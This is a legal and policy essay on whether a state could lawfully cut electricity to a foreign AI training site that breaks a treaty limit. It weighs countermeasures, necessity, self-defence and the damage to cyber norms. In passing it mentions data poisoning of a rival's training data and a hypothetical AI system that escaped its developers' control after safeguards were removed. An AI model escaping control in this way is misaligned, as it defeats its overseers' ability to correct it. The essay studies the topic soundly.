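Two American law professors, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, have argued that some sabotage of a rival's AI programme breaks no rule. In the *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, published by the Lieber Institute at the West Point military academy, they consider whether the United States could lawfully sabotage the data that China uses to train AI. Their main example is data poisoning, which means corrupting training data so that a model learns the wrong things.

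They think poisoning is unlikely to count as a use of force. It could be an unlawful intervention only if the United States were trying to dictate China's actions or take away a protected choice. They conclude that carefully designed operations might cross no legal threshold, but they don't recommend such operations.

Their reasoning about force extends to electricity if the operation affects only the AI site. A data centre that stops for three days and then restarts has arguably suffered less lasting harm than one with secretly corrupted data. Blacking out a town is different because it cuts power to people who have nothing to do with the project. According to *Scenario 17* in the Cyber Law Toolkit, which also contains the CCDCOE's hypothetical blackout, Norway has said that digital sabotage of a power grid could amount to force if it severely disrupts the functioning of the state.

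The reasoning about intervention applies less well to cutting the power. Poisoned data can slow a project without anyone demanding anything of the Chinese government. The enforcing state would be cutting the power to make the host stop the training run, which is much closer to dictating the host's actions. The host's treaty promise weakens its complaint about interference with the project, but not about the town losing power.

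Corn and Jensen also don't consider in their post whether violating sovereignty is unlawful in itself. Britain's view is that it isn't, in which case a power cut confined to the site might need no excuse. Most governments that have taken a position would probably see a three-day shutdown of a large industrial site as a breach of sovereignty, so the enforcing state would need an excuse.

The post mentions a power failure at an Iranian uranium site, which Corn and Jensen attribute to Israel. This is closer to the worked case than poisoned data is, but they cite it only as an example of sabotage and do not analyse whether it was lawful.

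They also conclude that China's AI research is, in most cases, not an unlawful intervention against the United States. That largely rules out justifying sabotage as a countermeasure, because a countermeasure must respond to an unlawful act. A treaty limiting AI training would change this, because exceeding the limit could then be unlawful.

### Has the host state broken the agreement?

Article 22 of the Articles on State Responsibility excuses countermeasures, and Articles 49 to 54 set the conditions. The basic one is that the target state has already committed an internationally wrongful act. The International Law Commission (2001) describes countermeasures as a form of self-help open to abuse, particularly because some states are much stronger than others.

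In the worked case, a company exceeded the limit. International law does not attribute a private company's conduct to a state merely because the company operates there. The training would count as the state's conduct only if the state directed or controlled it, adopted it as its own, or had given the company governmental powers that it was exercising. A licence, a tax break or a government contract for something else would not be enough.

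General international law forbids a state from knowingly letting its territory be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. O'Meara (2025), in *Exploring the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defense in the Cyber Context*, explains that a host state can breach this duty by failing to take reasonable measures against hackers, even if their attack is not legally attributable to it. But hacking a foreign power company violates other states' rights in a way that training a model ordinarily does not, so without a treaty it would be hard to identify a violation that the host had failed to prevent.

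A treaty can solve this by requiring each party to prevent anyone on its territory from exceeding the limit. The host is then responsible for its own failure rather than for the company's conduct. If the treaty requires only reasonable steps, the host may not be in breach when the company has deceived competent inspectors, but any run over the limit is a breach if the host must ensure that none takes place.

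A state breaches a duty to prevent something only when that thing happens, so the enforcing state could not use a countermeasure against a training run that was still below the limit. With a low limit, the wait would be short. A 1,000 MW site might contain 700,000 AI chips, each performing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and would reach the limit of 10^24 operations in MIRI's draft in about an hour. With a limit a thousand times higher, the same site would need about six weeks, and much of the training would be finished before anybody could respond.

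Drafters could deal with that by adding duties that apply earlier, such as registering large sites and admitting inspectors. Refusing an inspection would then itself be a breach, and other states could prove a refusal much more easily than they could prove the number of calculations in a training run.

If the enforcing state honestly but wrongly believes that the host has broken the agreement, the power cut is unlawful and the enforcing state is responsible for it, so proof matters. The standard of proof is unsettled, but the Cyber Law Toolkit reports that international courts tend to require "clear and convincing evidence". A satellite image of a busy data centre would not meet that standard.

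### Which states may respond?

Under Article 49, only an injured state may take countermeasures. If an agreement is between two governments, a breach by one plainly injures the other. If the agreement has fifty parties, it is less clear that one company training a model injures a government on another continent.

The best argument for that government comes from Article 42, which covers obligations where one party's breach radically changes the position of all the others. The Commission's standard example is a disarmament treaty, in which each state gives up weapons because the others do. An agreement to limit AI training would work in much the same way. If this argument succeeds, every party is injured by a breach and can respond on its own account. The host could reply that a run slightly above the limit did not radically change anyone's position. That would be a good reply if the excess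 was small, but not if the run was a serious attempt at superintelligence.

If the argument fails, the enforcing state has to rely on a disputed right of uninjured states to act. It could claim that the host breached an obligation owed to a group of states or to the whole international community, or that an injured state had asked for help. Delerue notes in *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace* that governments often confuse these claims. By June 2025, 33 states had published positions on cyber operations and international law, and he found that 11 of them had commented on countermeasures by uninjured states.

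| Government's view | Response to a breach of an obligation owed to a group or to all states | Response at an injured state's request |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted | Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, Ireland, Poland | Costa Rica, Estonia, Ireland |
| Favours or is open to it | Denmark | New Zealand |
| Not permitted | None | Canada, France |
| Unclear | United Kingdom | Denmark, United Kingdom |

The middle column makes support look broader than it is. Austria and Colombia refer to obligations owed to the international community as a whole, and Poland and Ireland emphasise peremptory norms, such as the ban on aggression. An AI treaty would create obligations only among its parties, so these governments might not accept countermeasures to enforce it.

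The leading AI powers have not endorsed the idea either. The United States is not among the 11, and China's published position does not mention countermeasures. Delerue records that in 2017 a Chinese representative urged states to avoid introducing "force, deterrence and countermeasures into cyberspace". The list may soon change, since ComplexDiscovery reports that Slovenia published a position in 2026 and that Estonia plans to revise its own.

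The International Court of Justice rejected countermeasures by an uninjured state in the 1986 Nicaragua case. The United States had claimed to be helping Nicaragua's neighbours, but the Court said that only the victims themselves could have taken countermeasures. Delerue points out that the American actions included force and that the neighbours had not asked for help, so the Court might rule differently in another case.

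Some lawyers want to widen the right to take collective countermeasures. Strasberg and Gherezghiher (2025) propose a four-factor test for them, which they base on the prohibition of aggression and the due diligence duties that result from it. That basis fits the worked case poorly, because training a model is not aggression. Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, concludes that states not injured even indirectly have no such right, but may help an injured state take its own countermeasures if the help doesn't otherwise break international law. An ally could therefore share evidence about the training run, but it would have a much weaker legal case if its own hackers cut the power.

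In 2001 the Commission left open whether the "lawful measures" that Article 54 preserves the right of uninjured states to take include countermeasures. An uninjured state enforcing the norm would therefore be relying on a rule that some governments accept, at least two reject in part, and most have not addressed.

### The demand and the deadline

Before taking countermeasures, an injured state must call on the host to stop the breach, then give notice of its decision and offer to negotiate. These steps can follow one another quickly, and long negotiations beforehand may already have satisfied the first requirement.

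The enforcing state might want to skip the notice because the company could use the time to bring in generators or copy its work to another site. Article 52 allows this for urgent countermeasures needed to preserve a state's rights. The International Law Commission was thinking of a state that moves its money out of foreign banks before it can be frozen, which is a reasonable comparison. But the exception covers only the notice and the offer to negotiate, so the enforcing state would still have to make a demand, even if it gave the host only a day to respond.

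A countermeasure must also aim to make the host comply, not to punish it, so a fixed 72-hour outage is a strange choice. If the host orders the company to stop six hours into the outage and offers any reparation it owes, the enforcing state has to restore the power. If the company is still training after 72 hours, the enforcing state could in principle keep the power off. It would do better to announce that the outage will end when inspectors confirm that the training run has stopped.

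The host could object that the operation stops the computers directly, so it is not meant to persuade anybody. The objection has some force if the enforcing state only wants to set a rival back by three days. It is weaker if the enforcing state has demanded that the government close the site, since the outage then pressures the government to do so.

Under the conditions on reversibility, cutting the power is easier to defend than breaking equipment. Article 49 requires a state, as far as possible, to choose measures that let it resume meeting its obligations later. The company cannot recover three lost days, but the Commission accepts that some effects will be irreversible. Ruining the chips or the transformers would be much harder to defend, because irreparable damage can amount to punishment.

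The agreement may impose further limits. Taking countermeasures does not release a state from any dispute settlement procedure that applies between it and the host, and a treaty can exclude countermeasures entirely. World Trade Organization members, for example, need authorisation before they suspend trade concessions in response to a breach. If an AI agreement required similar permission from its governing council, a party that cut the power without it would break the agreement. Countermeasures must also stop if the breach has ended and the dispute is before a court whose decisions bind both sides, unless the host is not taking part in good faith.

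### Proportionality, force and the neighbours

Article 51 requires a countermeasure to be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights in question. Two older disputes show how much room for argument this leaves.

In 1978 France refused to let the airline Pan Am switch to a different size of aircraft in London on flights from the American west coast to Paris. The United States decided to suspend all Air France flights to Los Angeles. This would have cost the French side more than the refusal cost the American side, but the arbitrators did not find it clearly disproportionate because they also considered the principle at stake. The enforcing state could similarly argue that a dangerous training run justifies a response that does more damage than the run has caused so far.

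The other dispute supports the host's position. After Hungary abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube, Czechoslovakia diverted much of the river for its own power plant. The International Court of Justice held in 1997 that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river. The enforcing state has no claim to any of the host's electricity, so it would struggle to justify taking a town's supply for three days.

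Disconnecting only the AI site would probably be proportionate. The company would lose money, but the Commission accepts that countermeasures can harm private businesses. A three-day outage for a town of 50,000 households probably would not be proportionate, unless the danger were exceptional and the enforcing state could not isolate the site.

A regional blackout would not be a lawful countermeasure even if it were proportionate. Countermeasures cannot involve force, and an outage likely to kill people would probably count as force. They also cannot affect obligations to protect fundamental human rights. The Commission quotes a UN committee's distinction between putting pressure on a country's "governing elite" and inflicting suffering on its most vulnerable people. The rules on force and proportionality would still bind the enforcing state even if it could show that its human rights obligations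 do not extend to people in another country.

The host's breach excuses only what the enforcing state does to the host, so the enforcing state cannot rely on it if the operation spreads across a border and shuts down part of a neighbour's grid. But a neighbour that only has to buy more expensive electricity elsewhere probably has no complaint against the enforcing state, unless that state had promised not to interrupt the supply.

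### The plea of necessity

Necessity does not require a breach by the host. It could therefore apply if the company had deceived the host's government, or if the host had never joined the agreement. (It is different from military necessity, a concept from the law of armed conflict, as the ICRC points out.)

The conditions for pleading necessity are much stricter. Under Article 25, in the text published by the UN General Assembly, a state can plead necessity only if nothing else would protect one of its essential interests from a grave and imminent peril. The act must also not seriously impair an essential interest of the state to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community.

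A British operation in 1967 is the usual example of a case that could meet this test. The oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* had run aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters, and was leaking oil towards the coast. After other attempts to deal with the spill failed, the British government bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. The danger was obvious, there was little left to damage, and no government protested.

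The danger from a training run is much harder to establish. Protecting a population from catastrophe is undoubtedly an essential interest, and an AI system beyond human control could be a grave peril. But exceeding a limit on calculations does not show that the resulting system would be dangerous. States would probably set the limit low as a precaution, so that they did not have to identify the dangerous runs individually. MIRI's draft presumes that unauthorised runs aim at superintelligence, but this would not help because it concerns the developer's purpose, not the chance of success.

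The International Court of Justice considered a similar problem in the Danube case, where Hungary said the dam threatened its drinking water and environment. The Court held that fear of a possible peril was not enough, but that a distant peril can still be imminent if the harm is already clearly certain and inevitable. Experts disagree about whether superintelligence would cause a catastrophe, so a government could hardly prove that one unfinished model would.

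The enforcing state's best reply is that waiting for certainty could make action impossible. A river can be monitored for years while engineers change their plans, but an AI system that escaped control might leave no time to respond. The Commission also accepts some scientific uncertainty if a state can clearly establish the peril from the available evidence. The number of calculations alone would be weak evidence, but leaked tests showing that an earlier version of the system had escaped its developers' control would be strong evidence, particularly if the company had removed its safeguards and continued training.

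Even if the evidence were strong, the power cut would have to be the only way to prevent the harm. The plea fails if the host could close the site or sanctions would work in time, even if those methods are slower or more expensive. It is also unclear how a 72-hour outage would remove the danger if the company could resume on the fourth day. The argument would be stronger if the outage gave inspectors time to reach the site, or kept the computers off while the host's government obtained a court order.

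The effect on the host depends on who loses power. Cutting power only to the AI project would probably not seriously impair one of the host's essential interests, especially if the host had promised not to allow such projects. Three days without electricity could seriously impair a town's water supply and medical care, and a regional blackout certainly would.

*Necessity in International Law* (Manton 2016) describes the plea of necessity as letting a state breach an obligation owed to a "less imperilled State". That comparison is awkward if the AI system threatens everybody. The enforcing state could say that it was protecting the host too, but the host could answer that it faced the same danger and had now also lost its electricity. For a regional blackout, the host's answer is convincing unless the danger from AI was both enormous and nearly certain.

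A state also cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the situation. An enforcing state with its own advanced AI projects might face this objection, particularly if it had broken the agreement first or had sold chips to the company. Even if the plea succeeded, Article 27 leaves open the possibility of compensation, so a town that lost power could still have a claim through its government.

### Could a training run be an armed attack?

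Self-defence is the only one of the three excuses that can justify force, so it would be the enforcing state's only realistic argument for shutting down a regional grid. But self-defence requires an armed attack, and a training run in another country does not injure anyone or destroy anything.

The enforcing state would have to argue that an attack was imminent. O'Meara reports that almost all states and scholars reject self-defence against indeterminate future threats. Many scholars accept it against an imminent attack, but state practice is inconclusive. Some of these scholars judge imminence by the attack's timing, seriousness and likelihood, and by whether the victim is about to lose its last chance to defend itself.

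The strongest argument for self-defence rests on that last consideration. Suppose the host's leaders have said they will use the finished system to disable a rival's nuclear forces, and intelligence confirms they have a plan. Once the system works, the rival may have no defence left. On this view, the last chance to respond comes during training, even if the attack is months away.

However, the argument depends on the host having a plan, and the training run does not prove that it has one. O'Meara distinguishes preparations that give a state the ability to attack from actions that show it has committed to attacking. Training a powerful model is at most a preparation, and the model could have many other uses. If every dangerous capability counted as an imminent attack, states could bomb each other's weapons factories in peacetime.

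Governments rejected a similar argument in 1981, after Israel bombed Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq. Israel said it had to act before the reactor started operating, because a later strike could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Israel had also identified a last chance to act, but it had not persuaded other governments that Iraq was about to attack.

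Self-defence is an even weaker argument when the danger is that the company might accidentally lose control of its system, because nobody is planning an attack, however many people might die. Necessity fits better, but it does not permit a regional blackout either.

Corn and Jensen are fairly permissive about sabotage, but they reach the same conclusion about self-defence. They consider it "extremely unlikely" that China's AI development would count as an imminent armed attack or a use of force against the United States.

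The company's private status would be a further difficulty. Some states hold that a victim may use force against private attackers if the host state is unwilling or unable to stop them. O'Meara finds little state practice supporting this doctrine, and France rejects it in the cyber context. Its supporters would allow force against the attackers but not against the host state, so it would be a poor justification for shutting down a public grid.

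Even if an attack were imminent, the enforcing state could use force only as a last resort. If it could disconnect the AI site without cutting off anyone else, it would have to do that instead. It could also attack only military targets connected with the imminent attack, and it would have to avoid excessive harm to civilians. A regional blackout could meet those conditions only in an extreme case.

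### The result for each power layout

The table assumes that the host has joined the agreement, that the AI site provides no public services of its own, and that the operation works as planned.

| What the operation shuts down | Countermeasure | Necessity | Self-defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plant serving only the site | Plausible, if the host breached the agreement and ignored a demand | Unlikely, because the peril is hard to prove | No |
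| A whole substation shared with a town | Weak, because the harm to the town is probably disproportionate | Very unlikely | No |
| Only the site's supply from a shared substation | Plausible, on the same conditions as for the plant | Unlikely, for the same reason as for the plant | No |
| The regional grid | No, because the outage would probably be a use of force | No | Only against an actual or imminent armed attack, if nothing less would stop it |

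If the site also ran hospital systems, the two plausible entries would be much weaker, because cutting the power could harm patients even if nobody else lost electricity. The enforcing state could improve its position by warning the hospitals and giving them time to switch to other computers.

Secrecy would also weaken the case for a countermeasure. A government could demand that the host stop the run, then cut the power itself in what it claimed was an emergency, and deny any involvement. But if the host proved who was responsible, the government would have to admit to the operation before it could justify it, and explain why it had lied.

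## Would a lawful power cut still weaken the norm?

Suppose the host has agreed to the operation by treaty, the enforcing state cuts power only to the AI site, and the outage ends when inspectors arrive. Such an operation would break no obligation, so it would not breach norm 13(f), but it could still make governments less reluctant to switch off one another's electricity.

For political scientists, a norm is more than its text. *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (Hollis and Finnemore, 2016) defines norms as a group's shared expectations about proper behaviour. Each time a state follows a norm or fails to, it affects the group's understanding of what the norm requires. Habit alone can create a norm if nobody objects. For example, people at a week of meetings come to think of the chairs they chose on Monday as theirs.

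States accused of disrupting power or water abroad in peacetime have so far denied it or kept quiet. The enforcing state would apparently be the first to admit cutting another country's electricity in peacetime and to claim a right to do so. What 13(f) means in practice would then depend on how other governments reacted.

### Access before any violation

The enforcing state probably could not wait until the host broke the agreement to begin preparing. Buchanan and Cunningham (2020) explain in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* that many operations with a powerful or tailored effect require substantial reconnaissance and preparation inside the target network. The enforcing state would therefore have to enter the host's grid while the host was still complying with the agreement. It might have to enter other parties' grids too, since it could not know which would cheat.

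Trying to spare the public could make this worse. Disconnecting one customer without affecting the neighbouring town probably requires more knowledge of the grid than blacking out both, and so a longer or deeper intrusion.

A host that found the intruders would struggle, as states usually do, to tell spying from preparation for an attack. Even a truthful explanation would not reassure it much, because access that can disconnect an AI site might also help cause a wider blackout in a war. Buchanan and Cunningham worry about a crisis between the United States and China in which one side discovers such preparations and responds with force. Those two countries are also the most likely to need an AI agreement enforced against them, and finding foreign hackers in the grid would be especially risky when one of them had just been accused of cheating.

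Hendrycks and Khoja say that preparing to disrupt rivals' technology is already the job of military cyber commands, even when little is at stake. If so, a policy of enforcing AI agreements this way might cause few extra intrusions.

A lawful power cut would still change what governments could say about intrusions. The United States can condemn the Volt Typhoon intrusions partly because no government openly defends hidden access to another country's civilian networks. If such access became an accepted way to prepare for treaty enforcement, any intruder could offer that explanation. Hollis and Finnemore think the United States never admitted a role in Stuxnet partly because it feared normalising attacks to which it was itself vulnerable.

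### How other states could use the exception

The International Court of Justice held in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment that a state's departure from a customary rule can change the rule only if the state claims a new right or exception and other states accept that claim in principle. Alexianu (2026), in *Has the U.S. Operation Against Maduro Changed the Prohibition on the Use of Force?*, applies this test to the Caracas raid and finds no new exception, since the United States never gave a legal justification for others to accept. In the count he cites, 119 states criticised the raid and 25 supported it. He concludes that the ban on force is legally unchanged, though its practical authority has weakened.

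The enforcing state would give a legal justification for the power cut, and other states could use it too if it won acceptance. Norm 13(f) is especially vulnerable to this because it covers only operations that breach international law. As governments come to regard more operations as lawful, the norm covers fewer of them without being amended.

How far the exception spread would depend on its legal basis. A treaty clause would be hard to reuse, since a country that suspects its upstream neighbour of breaking a river treaty cannot cite an AI agreement to justify switching off the neighbour's dam. But a state can take countermeasures in response to the breach of almost any obligation. If governments accepted a power cut against an AI project as a lawful countermeasure, the downstream country could cite that as a precedent. The plea of necessity would also be easy to copy, since governments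 often believe that their essential interests are in danger.

Calling a lawful power cut a special case would not reliably prevent it from weakening the norm. When the United States recognised Kosovo in 2008, it said that it would never accept Kosovo as a precedent. Russia replied that there was nothing special about Kosovo. Six months later Russia recognised South Ossetia and Abkhazia, two breakaway regions of Georgia, and President Dmitry Medvedev said their peoples had the right to decide their own future. *Alternate Endings of Norm Contestation* (Stimmer, 2025) discusses both cases. Russia might well have done the same without Kosovo, and many states rejected its argument. But the American disclaimer evidently did not stop Russia from making a similar claim for its own cause.

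### Norms that survive exceptions

Rules with exceptions can also last a long time. The UN Charter has allowed self-defence since 1945, and its ban on force still stands even though governments have claimed self-defence many times, not always convincingly. Perhaps a norm against unlawful attacks on infrastructure could also survive a few lawful ones.

*International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023) compared disputes over a range of norms. It found that norms tend to weaken when challengers reject their core claims, but stay robust when the argument is only about how to apply them, provided that argument does not become permanent. An enforcing state would be arguing about application if it said "we support 13(f), and this operation complied with it", but it would be attacking the norm itself if it said power supplies deserve no protection when superintelligence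 is at stake.

Stimmer adds that the reason for an act matters more to a norm's stability than the act itself. Governments that agree on the reason still know roughly what to expect next time, even if they dispute whether it justified a particular operation. They can't predict this if they accept the operation without agreeing why. For example, in 2011 Russia and China let the Security Council authorise a no-fly zone over Libya without accepting the principle that other states may step in to protect a population from its own government. They cited special circumstances instead, and Russia later resisted resolutions on Syria.

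A power cut against a frightening AI project could easily end as the Libya case did. Many governments might be quietly relieved that somebody had stopped it. If some of them justified the power cut by the treaty, others by necessity, and the rest said nothing, nobody would know when the next one was acceptable.

The self-defence exception to the ban on force has also grown, which makes its history less reassuring. Stimmer notes that in the 1980s and 1990s many states disputed American claims to self-defence against countries that sheltered terrorists. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, most states accepted such a claim against Afghanistan, which narrowed the ban. The ban could withstand this because it is binding and governments invoke it constantly. Norm 13(f) is voluntary and governments have rarely cited it, so one prominent exception could become what it is best known for.

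Governments can at least object to a precedent they dislike. In 2014 the United States indicted five members of the Chinese military for hacking American companies. Hollis and Finnemore interpret the indictment as an attempt to stop commercial spying from becoming normal. China agreed to denounce the practice the following year, though experts doubted its sincerity. A host state's allies could similarly use the Global Mechanism to reject the enforcing state's reasoning.

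### Healey's proposal for Venezuela

Some specialists already recommend disrupting infrastructure as a moderate way to put pressure on another government. One is Jason Healey, who helped set up the first American military cyber command in 1998. Less than three weeks after the Caracas raid, he suggested in *The Case for Cyber Pressure Against Venezuela* (Healey, 2026) that the United States could use a sustained cyber campaign to make Venezuela's new leaders comply with its demands. The possible targets include government computers, the state oil company, ports, telecommunications and the electricity grid.

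He calls such operations "nonlethal, reversible, plausibly deniable, and affordable", and prefers them to further air strikes or an invasion. His main safeguard is to keep the demands small and precise. The United States might press Venezuela to pay disputed oil claims, release political prisoners or stop threatening Guyana, but not to hold free elections, which he thinks no cyber campaign could achieve. He would allow disruption of critical infrastructure only if military and legal assessments found that the effect on civilians was not disproportionate. He proposes no review outside the American government.

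Healey reports objections from Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan, who have argued that cyber operations are poor tools of coercion because their effects are uncertain, they hurt less than conventional force and the victim can repair the weakness once it knows about it. Healey answers that repairs are slow, that Venezuela's defences are poor and that American forces remain nearby if the pressure fails. Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours military restraint, similarly finds that states have largely failed to compel or signal with cyber operations. These are mostly doubts about whether the campaign would work. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, came closer to the question of norms in 2019, when it warned that pre-emptive cyber operations risked "changing the rules of the game".

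A campaign that might include the grid is hard to call "nonlethal." During Venezuela's major blackout in 2019, 26 people reportedly died, six of them children, as hospitals struggled to keep equipment running, according to RUSI. A short, well-planned outage would be much less dangerous, but Healey has in mind repeated disruptions over a long period.

Deniability also fits poorly with his main safeguard, a precise demand, because Venezuela can meet the demand only if it knows who is making it. In his article's opening scenario, the government receives a ransom note with instructions to pay the US Treasury. If everyone knows who is responsible, deniability mainly lets the United States avoid explaining its actions.

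Healey concedes that such a campaign would be legally questionable and that adversaries could learn from it. He suggests that China might use the same method to make small countries stop backing Taiwan. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), which he wrote with the political scientist Robert Jervis, describes two decades of growing cyber aggression as "a ratchet, not a pendulum". That is a good reason to doubt that a Venezuelan campaign would remain an isolated case.

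The AI enforcer would have a much better reason to act than an oil debt, since the host would have broken an agreement about a shared danger. But it would describe its operation as limited, reversible and proportionate, which are almost the same terms Healey uses. Any government can say that about its own operation, so these claims would do little to keep the exception narrow.

### Three alternatives

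The enforcing state may have other ways to stop the project, and some would cost the norm nothing.

| Measure | Hidden access needed | Cost to the norm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host disconnects the site | None | None | The host may refuse |
| Other states withhold chips and services | None | None | Too slow to stop a run on chips already installed |
| A cyber operation stops the site's own computers | The company's network | Moderate | May interrupt other services on the same computers |
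| A cyber operation cuts the site's supply from the public grid | The public grid | High, even if lawful | May spread to other users |

Disconnection by the host is the best of these options for the norm, because no state enters another's network. It could help the norm a little by showing that governments can enforce an AI agreement without interfering with one another's infrastructure.

Refusing to sell chips is not a cyber operation, so it raises no question under 13(f), although it might breach a trade agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the fragile supply chains for advanced AI hardware for months or years. That would hurt a project that still needed chips but have little effect on one that already had enough to finish its training run. Withholding services, such as software support or rented computing power, might work faster, but states would have to avoid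 cutting off any hospital or bank that used the same supplier. Remotely disabling equipment the host already owned would be a cyber operation, with much the same problems as the third alternative.

An operation against the site's own computers would still set a precedent, and a worse one as more governments designate data centres as critical infrastructure. But the intruders would be in an AI company's network, where they could not black out a city, so the host would have less reason to suspect preparations for war. Such operations can also be selective. Hollis and Finnemore note that Stuxnet infected similar systems around the world but took effect only at the Iranian uranium plant at Natanz. An operation that ruined the AI site's hardware, as Stuxnet ruined about a thousand centrifuges, could fall under the norm's damage clause, so one that only stopped the computers would be easier to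 defend.

Cutting power from a plant that serves only the site would have a similar effect on the norm, because the enforcing state would not need access to the public grid.

### Which features matter most?

Getting permission beforehand would do the most to limit the damage to the norm. If the host had accepted the operation in a treaty, or the Security Council had approved it, a state without such permission could not easily claim the same exception. Permission would also settle the reason for the operation in advance, and Stimmer's work suggests that stable expectations depend on this.

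Independent review comes next, because it stops the enforcing state from being the only judge of its own case. The UN's terrorism sanctions show how much this can help. After European judges objected that people on the sanctions list could not challenge their listing fairly, the Security Council gave up some of its freedom to decide by having a largely independent Ombudsperson review requests for removal. Stimmer reports that listed people then brought fewer court cases and that courts became more accepting of the system.

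A power cut leaves less time for review than a sanctions list does. Ideally, reviewers would confirm the breach before the operation, even if they had only a day, and examine the harm to the public afterwards. They would also have to seem fair to governments outside the leading AI powers. Zimmermann and colleagues found that in recent disputes, doubts about the fairness of international institutions led challengers to reject norms outright. A council of the United States and China that reviewed its own members' operations would raise such doubts.

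Publicity matters mainly because the other two features depend on it. Reviewers cannot assess an operation that nobody admits to, and other governments cannot tell whether it stayed within its authority. Stimmer also argues that a norm weakens when states know about a hidden exception and say nothing, which could happen if a secret operation leaked. But openness alone could do harm, because a state that publicly claimed a broad right to cut off treaty violators would give others more to copy than one that said nothing.

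Keeping the effect narrow is essential for people living near the site, and an operation that didn't would probably be unlawful anyway. But a narrow effect protects the norm less than it seems to, because a precise and harmless power cut is the kind other governments would most like to imitate. The Strategist's *Cyber isn’t the whole story in Venezuela*, an Australian commentary, already describes power and telecommunications as "operational terrain" that states may target to shape decisions in a crisis. Its advice is about defence, but it treats such pressure as something to expect.

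Even with these features, cutting the power would require hidden access unless the treaty provided a substitute. The parties could openly install a switch on the site's own supply line, with the grid operator's knowledge, and let an international body control it. No foreign state would then need to break into the grid beforehand. The host could still remove the switch, but inspectors would notice.
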